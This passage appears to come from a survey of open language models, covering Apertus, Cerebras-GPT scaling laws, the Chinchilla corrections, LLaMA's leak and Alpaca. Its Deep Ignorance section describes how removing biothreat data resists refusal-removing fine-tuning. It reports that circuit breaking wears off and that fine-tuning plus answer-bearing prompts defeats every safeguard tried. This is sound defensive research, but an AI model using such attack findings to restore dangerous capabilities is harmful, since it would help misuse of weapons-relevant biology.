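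The Swiss project Apertus, led by two universities and the national supercomputing centre, is larger. In September 2025 it released models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages, about 50 times as much text as Pythia. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a second generation from October 2026 that can also take in images and sound. The weights, code and recipes are public, and all the training datasets can be downloaded. The project had removed text from websites whose owners objected to automated collection, even if the text had been copied before they objected. This should make a repeat of the Books3 dispute less likely.

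The final Apertus 1.5 models have a standard open licence, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them. This requirement also lets the project send updates to its users. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models still trail open-weight models whose developers withhold the data, and that they are becoming rarer because development has become more expensive and complicated.

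These models meet Pythia's first two requirements better than its third. Apertus has two sizes, but in the second generation the smaller one received about 4 trillion further tokens and the larger one about 2 trillion, so a difference between them could come from size or from training. Instella-MoE has a single size. This makes sense for developers who want people to use their models, since eight carefully matched sizes would cost a great deal and most users would want only the best one. But researchers who want to plot some behaviour against size, with everything else nearly constant, still have reason to use Pythia, while those studying instruction training or reasoning are better off with a newer model.

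### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Pythia's design was also the basis for an experiment on safeguards. Earlier attempts to stop people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. One likely reason is that training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned that knowledge.

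A team from EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute trained several models with the architecture of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. It trained each on 550 billion tokens of newer text, and the last 50 billion contained more specialised and instructional material. The team left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

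The filter works in up to two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a blocklist and keeps those with fewer than two, which make up more than 90% of the data. A small language model, fine-tuned on documents labelled by experts, can then classify the rest so that the harmless ones are also kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more blocklist terms, 8.4% of the main training data.

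O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is close to weapons research but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that gives the model one option at a time and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

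The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on these subjects, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models to which the team had added the strongest existing safeguards after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful subjects disrupt its internal activity. It wore off quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

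When the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work well together, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by prompts that contained the answer. The team also tried teaching the models false biology to make them even harder to retrain, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the test.

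The method may also work only for factual knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to explain a laboratory technique. A model needs no such facts to insult someone or to be willing to help with a harmful request, so removing documents does not prevent either behavior.

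It is hard to say how much this would protect a more capable model. The experiment used only one model size, and its models were weaker than others of that size because the team stopped training once the unfiltered one got half of the WMDP-Bio questions right. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can usually run thousands more. The team thinks an attacker would have more trouble finding good training text than getting enough computing power. The wider WMDP project, which also covers subjects other than biology, cost over $200,000, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous documents would take more expertise. It is unknown how much of that text an attacker would need.

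## Cerebras-GPT and its public scaling law

In March 2023 Cerebras, a company that builds computers for AI, published a family of models in which larger models were trained on more text, whereas all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) wanted each model to reach the lowest possible loss for the computation it used, and *Cerebras-GPT* includes a formula for predicting that loss.

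### How large a model, and how much text?

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the size of a model has to halve the text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described the trade-off with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model size and unlimited training text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited training text.

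The table shows this calculation for three models that each use 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which estimates E at 1.817.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 80.8 billion | 0.578 | 0.213 | 2.609 |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 0.357 | 0.354 | 2.529 |
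| 4 billion | 5.05 billion | 0.221 | 0.588 | 2.626 |

Under the formula, the best model size grows as computation to the power β / (α + β), and the best amount of text grows as computation to the power α / (α + β). If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, so with a hundred times the computation, the best model is ten times larger and is trained on ten times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the power for model size in three ways. They first trained each size of model for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of computation, which gave 0.50. Next they fixed nine computation budgets, trained models of various sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. Finally, they fitted the whole formula to all their runs and got 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.73.

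The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first method, which paired 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens and 10 billion parameters with 205 billion tokens. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, which outperformed the company's own Gopher, had exactly this ratio. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the academic and professional questions in MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

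Outsiders could not repeat the work because DeepMind kept its models and its training text, MassiveText, private, and the paper showed the losses of individual runs only as coloured dots on a chart. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on C4, a public collection of web pages, and on code from GitHub, and again found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. But they had only two comparable models at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher.

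### Seven models with 20 tokens per parameter

Dey and colleagues trained their models on the Pile, which anyone could download at the time. They tested several ratios and found that about 20 tokens per parameter was again the most efficient. They released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, along with their code. The last column of the table gives the loss of a second set of models, trained with maximal update parameterisation.

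| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss on Pile test text | Loss with the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.2 billion | 2.608 | 2.588 |
| 256 million | 5.1 billion | 2.349 | 2.359 |
| 590 million | 11.8 billion | 2.181 | 2.155 |
| 1.3 billion | 26.3 billion | 1.997 | 1.984 |
| 2.7 billion | 53.0 billion | 1.834 | 1.846 |
| 6.7 billion | 133.2 billion | 1.704 | – |
| 13 billion | 257.1 billion | 1.572 | – |

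This design suits studies of how to use a given amount of compute, but it makes the suite awkward for most experiments that researchers run on Pythia. The largest model trained on over a hundred times as much text as the smallest, so if it has memorised more, the cause could be its size or the extra text. The number of tokens per training step also varies, from 246,000 to about 2.2 million, and the learning rate schedule differs between some models.

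The team had the same numerical problems as OPT's engineers. Loss scaling alone did not keep training stable in models with more than about 1.3 billion parameters, so they switched to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a much wider range of values but lower precision than float16, and used it for every model they released.

### Working with the law

The published scaling law predicts the loss of a model with about 20 tokens per parameter from f, the number of operations used to train it:

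L(f) = (f / (5.984 × 10²²))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

Cerebras counted 2.3 × 10²² operations for training the 13-billion-parameter model, a little more than six per parameter per token. Dividing by 5.984 × 10²² gives 0.384, and raising that to the power −0.0737 gives 1.073. Adding 0.5066 gives a predicted loss of 1.580, and the measured loss was 1.572. Ten times the computation would multiply the 1.073 term by 0.844, reducing the predicted loss to 1.412.

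A scaling law should fit the models it was derived from, so predicting a model outside that set is a better test. Dey and colleagues had earlier fitted a similar law to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the 13-billion-parameter model came within 0.5% of its prediction. This was a fairly short extrapolation, since the 13-billion model used less than four times the computation of the 6.7-billion one.

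Anyone can also use the law to estimate how much a model's loss increases when its developer chooses a different ratio of training tokens to parameters. The table makes this comparison for Pythia models, which were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. The predicted losses are for models trained with the same computation but 20 tokens per parameter.

| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Operations | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Excess |
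|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4,284 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.054 | 2.504 | 22% |
| 410 million | 731 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.849 | 1.971 | 6.6% |
| 1 billion | 300 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1.782 | 1.845 | 3.5% |
| 2.8 billion | 107 | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.690 | 1.720 | 1.8% |
| 12 billion | 25 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.576 | 1.582 | 0.4% |

Pythia also differs from Cerebras-GPT in its tokeniser and internal design, so the ratio of training tokens to parameters may not explain every fraction of a percent of Pythia's excess loss. Dey and colleagues converted the losses to allow for the different tokenisers. The excess falls steadily within the Pythia family as the ratio approaches 20, which is hard to explain by a design difference that all the Pythia models share.

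### Why developers train small models for longer

A compute-optimal model is the best use of a training budget, but it is usually not the best model of its size. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of common sense, science and reading, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | Cerebras-GPT | Pythia | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 2.8 billion | 0.462 | 0.513 | 0.510 |
| 6.7 to 6.9 billion | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
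| 12 to 13 billion | 0.570 | 0.562 | 0.556 |

Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model took over five times as much computation to train as its Cerebras-GPT counterpart. At the largest size, where all three families had trained on a similar amount of text, Cerebras-GPT performed best. Dey and colleagues thought Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had trained on about four times as many tokens, was probably better still, but could not get access to test it.

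The 6.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model took almost the same number of operations to train and scored 0.512 and 0.513, respectively. The Cerebras model had a slightly lower loss, but the Pythia model would be the better choice for these tasks because it is less than half the size.

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model uses less compute each time someone runs it. According to the Cerebras scaling law, a compute-optimal model could match the loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with 4.3 × 10²¹ training operations, about 30% fewer than Pythia used. But it would need about 5.5 billion parameters, about twice as many as Pythia, and would therefore use about 5.5 billion more operations per token. After a little over 300 billion tokens of use, its total compute for training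 and use would exceed Pythia's. Dey and colleagues compared the two model families as a whole and put the break-even point at roughly 200 billion tokens.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, included this cost when calculating the best model size. They fixed the loss a developer wants and looked for the model that minimises

total computation = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

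A developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime could reduce total compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text until it is equally good. The developer has to guess the demand before training starts, and the calculation assumes that people would use both models equally.

A small model can replace a larger one only if it keeps improving with more text, and some researchers had expected small models to reach a limit. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test this. The loss of their 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although each further reduction took far more text than the last. They tested the larger models only up to 1,000 tokens per parameter and found no limit in that range either. But when they fitted the scaling-law formula only to runs with up to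 100 tokens per parameter, it predicted faster improvement than they saw in the longer runs.

Later developers have gone well beyond the Chinchilla ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times that ratio. Developers who publish weights have a further reason to train small models this way, because many of the people who download a model have only one graphics card to run it on.

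### Tuning a small model and carrying the settings upward

Before training a model, a developer must choose a learning rate and several similar settings. The best values usually change with the model's width, the length of the lists of numbers its layers work on. Trying many values on a large model is too expensive, so developers often copy them from earlier projects. Dey and colleagues copied settings this way for their main models and found that the losses scattered around the scaling law.

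Cerebras trained its second set of models with maximal update parameterisation, a method from 2021. The team searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters, where each trial takes little compute. For every larger model, they used the method's formulas to adjust the size of the random starting weights, the learning rates of certain layers and the scale of some activations according to the model's width. These adjustments keep the effect of a training step about the same in wide and narrow models, so the settings from the small model still work. All five models from 111 million to 2.7 billion parameters used a base learning rate of 0.006. In the main models of those sizes, the learning rate fell from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.0002 for the largest.

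On average, the new models had a loss 0.43% below the scaling law's prediction. By the same law, getting that improvement with the 2.7-billion-parameter model would otherwise take about 8% more computation, so the method is worth using if it requires almost no extra computation. But retraining a model with a different random seed changes its loss by around 0.35%. Compared directly with the main models, the new ones had lower loss at three sizes and higher loss at two, with an average improvement of about 0.3%.

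The better argument for maximal update parameterization (µP) is that it made training more predictable. The losses of the µP models varied around the scaling law by only 0.04%, compared with 0.66% for the main Cerebras-GPT models. Changing the random seed alone affects the loss by much more than 0.04%, so the close fit was probably partly luck. The team did not try µP on the two largest sizes, where bad settings waste the most money.

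### The developer's commercial interest

Cerebras sells the computers on which it trained the suite. It used a cluster of 16 CS-2 machines, each built around one very large chip, and a good part of the paper describes how easy the cluster is to program. Sixteen machines ran between 14.5 and 15.9 times as fast as one. This is nearly perfect scaling, but the paper's speed tests compare Cerebras's machines only with one another, so they do not show whether training on them was faster or cheaper than on another company's processors.

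Cerebras had less opportunity to overstate its results on loss and accuracy, because anyone can download the models and run the same tests. It also had no obvious reason to favor 20 tokens per parameter over any other ratio.

### Corrections to the 20-token rule

Dey and colleagues had confirmed DeepMind's ratio on public text, but the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published for their formula did not agree with that ratio. When Besiroglu and colleagues used those constants to calculate the best ratio for a model on Chinchilla's scale, they got about 70 tokens per parameter. They did not have the original results, so they recovered them from a chart in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They read each run's model size and computation from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 245 runs, and they excluded five as outliers.

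Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. The paper gave β as 0.28 instead of the more exact 0.2849, which raises the loss from limited text by 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. When Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula properly, the ratio came out at about 20.

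The rule survived because DeepMind's first two methods had not depended on the faulty fit. But other calculations used the published constants, including the savings that Sardana and colleagues estimated for smaller models. Their general argument still holds, but the 17% figure is uncertain.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15.2% from those they calculated from the models' dimensions. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time.

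DeepMind's second method fits parabolas, but the true curve is usually not symmetrical, so a parabola's lowest point lies slightly to one side of the real minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that this happens even with perfect data, and that the error grows when the tested sizes cover a wide range or lie mostly on one side of the best one. They recovered the data for Llama 3 405B, a very large Meta model, from a published chart. The parabolas gave a token count about 60% higher than a fit of the whole formula did, but they estimated that this would waste only 6.5% of the computation, or about $1.4 million. Loss changes slowly near the minimum, so a developer can miss the ideal ratio by a fair amount without wasting much computation.

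The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the tokeniser. The Pile's training text is about 371 billion tokens with the GPT-2 vocabulary that Cerebras used and about 334 billion with Pythia's, so 20 tokens per parameter with the first vocabulary is about 18 with the second. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that, across 988 models that split text into shorter or longer pieces, the best model size grew in proportion to the number of bytes of text, not the number of tokens. A rule in bytes would therefore be easier to apply to other tokenisers and languages.

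### Learning from many public models

A developer normally has to train a series of small models to get a scaling law. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) asked how much of this training developers could avoid by using existing models. They collected training results for 485 models from more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT and BLOOM, and fitted over a thousand laws to them. In each family they predicted the loss of the largest model from the others. The best predictions were typically off by about 4%, which is close to the variation between random seeds.

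The scaling laws were much more accurate when Choshen and colleagues included checkpoints from partway through training, as long as they left out roughly the first tenth of each run. The final weights of a whole suite can't replace published intermediate checkpoints for this purpose.

They also tried borrowing the constants for model size from other researchers' work. In the OLMo family, this let them predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. For OPT, however, predictions for the 175-billion model were 15% off when they started from the 30-billion model, and worse from smaller ones. Part of the reason may be that OPT's engineers changed the largest model's learning rate by hand during training.

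*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) derived scaling laws from about 100 public models without training any new ones. The method assumes that performance depends on a few underlying abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into those abilities.

Developers also use small models to choose training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training 1,050 models across 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They trained each model on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio, because developers now commonly train small models for that long.

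For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model on ten multiple-choice tests. It did for about 80% of pairs when the small models had 150 million parameters. They then tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several model sizes and extrapolating to the largest. None chose the better dataset more often than simply comparing models of one size, given the same amount of computation.

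A scaling law can predict losses quite well and still be little help in choosing between two good datasets, because the difference between them may be smaller than the law's error. Magnusson and colleagues got better results on some tests by measuring the probability a small model gave to the right answer, since this can improve before the model's answers do. Their largest models had only a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the 80% figure would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

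### How far a fitted curve can reach

Researchers are still changing the scaling formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula's error far outside the fitted range was 2.32, only slightly lower than the Chinchilla formula's 2.46. When both formulas were fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, the combined formula's error was 1.57 and the Chinchilla formula's was 9.82.

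A more basic difficulty is that very different curves can fit the same runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then searched for other curves that fitted at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest run's computation. Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic curve implied that reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much computation as the most optimistic one implied.

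Part of this range comes from poor fitting, because the standard procedure often stops before finding the best curve. But better fitting does not eliminate the problem. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of about 75.

The danger of relying on a scaling law depends on how far a developer extrapolates. Cerebras used less than four times the compute of its previous model. The largest budget in DeepMind's second method was 3 × 10²¹ operations, and Chinchilla used about 190 times as much. Chinchilla's success is good evidence that the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters was much better than Gopher's, but one model cannot show that the curve was right in detail.

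The floor of a scaling law, the loss at which it levels off, is especially hard to determine because a lower floor with a slower decline can fit the same runs as a higher floor with a faster one. When Sardana and colleagues added longer runs to their fit, the floor rose from 0.17 to 1.45. Cerebras's floor of 0.5066 is less than a third of the lowest loss any of its models reached, so the seven models provide little evidence of where the floor is.

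## LLaMA, a restricted release that leaked

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later someone posted all four models on an anonymous forum, and by mid-March people were running the smallest one on their phones.

### Small models, more text

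Meta's team wanted models that were cheap to run and good for their size. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would be trained on about 200 billion tokens of text, but Meta's team found that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. The table shows how much text each model was trained on and its scores on MMLU, a set of academic and professional questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions.

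| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU | Truthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 35.1% | 33% |
| 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 46.9% | 47% |
| 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 57.8% | 52% |
| 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 63.4% | 57% |

According to *LLaMA*, the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests, although GPT-3 has more than 13 times as many parameters. Training the smaller model took about a quarter as much computation as training GPT-3, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Its weights fill 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 350 for GPT-3, so it could run on a single V100 graphics processor. Meta's code for OPT-175B needed 16.

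The largest model trained for about 21 days on 2,048 A100 processors. It did about as well as the best private models on many tests but trailed two of them on MMLU, where Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Google's PaLM 69.3%. Meta's team suspected that the model had been trained on too few books and academic papers, 177 gigabytes in all, while the developers of those two models had used up to 2 terabytes of books. Brief fine-tuning on instructions raised its MMLU score to 68.9%.

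The larger LLaMA models were more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test that had become famous because Lin, Hilton and Evans found that larger models of 2021 were often less truthful. The wording of Meta's prompts does not explain the difference, because three sizes of GPT-3 had scored 31%, 22% and 28% with prompts in the same style, and the smallest model scored highest. The larger LLaMA models were also more toxic, even when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful answer. On such prompts, an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1 rose from 0.081 for the smallest model to 0.141 for the largest.

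Meta trained LLaMA only on text that anyone could obtain. Two thirds of the text came from filtered Common Crawl pages and another 15% from C4, an existing collection of web text. The rest was source code, Wikipedia, books, scientific preprints and Stack Exchange. The team kept only code under permissive licences, but it was less careful with books and included Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile. The training data was "publicly available" in the sense that people could download it, whether or not its owners had agreed. Meta described the mixture in some detail but did not publish the assembled dataset.

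LLaMA is less suited than Pythia to comparisons across model sizes. Its two larger models trained on 40% more text than the two smaller ones and at half the peak learning rate, so a jump in results between 13 and 33 billion parameters could come from size, data or learning rate. Researchers valued LLaMA more for its strong performance. Some work needed both a strong model and access to its weights. *From Words to Watts* (2023), for example, measures the speed and energy use of LLaMA's largest version, with the two smallest for comparison. Researchers using a model through a paid service cannot measure its energy use this way because they have no access to the processors.

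### Who could have the weights

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives much the same reasons for sharing the models as the company had given for OPT, and adds that smaller models would let more people take part. The team again hoped that sharing the weights would save energy. It estimated that developing the models had taken about five months on 2,048 processors and emitted about 1,015 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

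To prevent misuse, Meta released LLaMA under a non-commercial licence and decided on applications for access case by case. The same groups could apply as for OPT-175B, but this time even the smallest model required an application.

Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions that came with the code for *LLaMA*, approved applicants then received an email with a signed link, a web address that itself grants permission to download, and pasted it into a script. The Decoder reported that many Reddit users said Meta had given them access without asking much. Such comments are weak evidence about Meta's checks, but even with stricter checks, Meta would still have relied on the licence once the files were on an applicant's computer, as with OPT-175B.

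### The leak

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone uploaded a torrent of LLaMA to 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, and everyone who downloads it can pass it on, so there is no central copy for the owner to remove.

A user soon posted the link on Meta's own GitHub page for LLaMA, in a proposal to add it to the official instructions. This was supposedly to save Meta the cost of sending out the data. Meta did not accept the change, but anyone could read the proposal. In a talk for AI Engineer, the programmer Simon Willison recalled that this was where people actually got the weights.

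Shawn Presser, who had made Books3, then published a script that downloaded all four models in under two hours, several times faster than the torrent. On GitHub, where he writes as shawwn, he explained that the torrent contained the leaker's copy of Meta's download script, with the leaker's personal link still in it. The link still worked, and Presser's script used it to fetch the files. Meta shut off the link within a couple of hours, but Presser had already copied the files to another server and pointed his script there.

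The leaked files came to 235 gigabytes, the size of 117 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the leak included all four models in full. If Presser was right about the link, the files came from somebody Meta had approved or somebody an approved person had shared them with. Solaiman had called gated downloads unreliable for this reason.

Meta did not deny the leak. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also began asking websites to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero told users that Meta wanted a LLaMA page taken down and invited both sides to discuss it in public.

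On 20 March, in Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), a firm acting for the company told GitHub that the page hosting Presser's script infringed Meta's rights in LLaMA, as did most of the copies other users had made of the page. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 pages. That figure indicates how many people had copied a short script within about two weeks, but nobody could count how many had the weights.

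Eleven days later GitHub received a reply, *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), disputing that the page infringed any copyright. American law lets people contest a takedown this way, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. Meta's claim was doubtful because copyright probably does not protect a model's weights. Even a win would have gained Meta little, since the company could make the weights harder to find on large sites but could not take down the torrent.

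### From a server to a phone

Anyone with the files still needed a computer that could run them. Meta had designed the smaller models to run on a single graphics processor, and hobbyists quickly got them running on much less powerful hardware.

One of them, Georgi Gerganov, rewrote the program that runs LLaMA so that it worked on ordinary computers, and called it llama.cpp. It could use a version of the model with four bits for each weight instead of 16, so that each stored weight takes one of only 16 values. This shrinks the smallest LLaMA model from about 13.5 gigabytes to about 4. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, recorded what happened over the next few days:

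| March 2023 | Device | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer with 4 gigabytes of memory | 10 seconds |
| 13 March | Pixel 6 phone | 26 seconds |
| 14 March | Pixel 5, an older phone | 1 second |

A 100-word answer is roughly 140 tokens, so it would have taken the Raspberry Pi over 20 minutes and the older phone a little over two minutes. The Pi was too slow to be useful as a chatbot. The change in speed between the two phones took a single day and needed no new hardware.

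The largest model became cheaper to run too. A commenter quoted by Presser had used 8-bit weights to fit it onto one A100 processor, which cost $1.50 an hour to rent, and thought its output was at least as good as that of the largest version of GPT-3. Others were disappointed, and Presser was unimpressed that the 33-billion-parameter model apparently could not identify Captain Picard of *Star Trek*. Part of the disagreement came from the settings for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Those in Meta's program produced poor text, and the results improved when users changed them.

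Willison had thought useful language models were years away from running on home computers. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) compares LLaMA with Stable Diffusion, the image generator that people had been able to run and modify at home since August 2022. Willison expected the same burst of experiments, which had already begun. By 18 March, Replicate's *Llama roundup* could list a week's worth of new projects, though it noted that Meta had not released the weights widely, "legitimately, at least".

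### Alpaca

LLaMA's models were base models, so a user who wanted a poem about pandas got better results by writing "Here is a poem about pandas:" than by asking for one. On 13 March, a group at Stanford University showed how cheaply others could make the models respond to requests.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe a two-step method. The first step was to collect many examples of instructions with good answers, which are expensive to get from people. The team started with 175 examples that people had written for an earlier project. They showed a few at a time to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, and prompted it to write 20 new tasks at once, with varied verbs and kinds of task, instructions of one or two sentences, and answers of fewer than 100 words. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500.

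They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on those examples. That took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100. They called the result Alpaca.

To test Alpaca, five of the students on the team compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. With so few comparisons, chance could shift Alpaca's share of wins by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a modest difference. The judges also saw mostly short, everyday requests, such as requests for emails and social media posts. Alpaca had learned to write in the style of the OpenAI model, and a reader may judge style more easily than accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of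 Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974.

The group published its data and recipe, and put up a website where anyone could try the model. It did not publish Alpaca's weights at first, and asked Meta for guidance. It allowed only academic use because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures. The website filtered harmful content and watermarked the model's text with a statistical pattern in word choice that lets others detect the text some of the time. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that neither measure would restrain people who trained their own copy.

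Alpaca's developers soon closed the demonstration website. They cited hosting costs and inadequate filters, and said the demonstration had mostly served its purpose. As with Galactica, closing the website did not affect what people could already download. The 52,000 training examples were public, so anyone with LLaMA's smallest model could skip generating them and rebuild Alpaca for under $100.

Meta had invited university researchers to apply for access to LLaMA, so Alpaca would probably have gone ahead without the leak, although the project is often described as a result of it. The leak let hobbyists whom Meta would have turned away follow the same recipe the next day, without a filter or university oversight.

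### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (US Senate, 2023). Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They called the leak predictable and said that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, but that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk.

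Their strongest example was a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needs money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note. They pointed out that the developer of a centrally run model can respond to abuse, whereas anyone could keep using LLaMA for fraud. They granted that open models help researchers find faults, and that without them a few large companies might control the technology.

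The senators gave Meta nine days to answer their questions. They asked how many researchers it had approved and how, what it had done to prevent a leak, whether it had considered providing access through an API, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' posts.

Their complaint about the missing risk assessment is fairly well supported. Meta's team had measured toxicity, stereotypes and truthfulness, but had written that these tests were not enough to understand the models' risks. None of the tests measured how much LLaMA would help someone commit fraud, or what would happen if the weights leaked. This was a step back from GPT-2, for which OpenAI had at least asked partners to study misuse before it published the largest model.

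The comparison with ChatGPT is less informative. GPT-J, OPT and BLOOM, which people could already download, were base models too and would also have tried to continue such a note. To judge the leak, one would need to know how much better or cheaper LLaMA's note was than theirs. The senators' claim that LLaMA was more sophisticated than earlier public models is better supported. On MMLU, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the largest LLaMA model scored 63.4%.

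Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The experts in that article saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI while Congress was deciding how to regulate the field.

### How much harm, and how much research

Presser expected the leak to do little harm. He wrote that people had once called the full-size GPT-2 dangerous too, and four years later nobody cared about it. He accepted that such models might become dangerous within ten years, but thought LLaMA was not dangerous yet. The comparison only partly supports his point, because LLaMA was far better than GPT-2 and could be useful to people who had no use for the older model. He also wrote this within days of the leak, before anyone could have observed its effects.

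Three months later, there was little evidence of actual misuse. The senators gave two examples. The first was that people had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, which is deceptive but far less serious than the malware and fraud in the letter's opening sentence. The second was Alpaca's website, which the senators said Stanford had closed because of incorrect and troubling answers. Giving wrong answers to visitors testing a model is a fault in the model and hardly a misuse of it.

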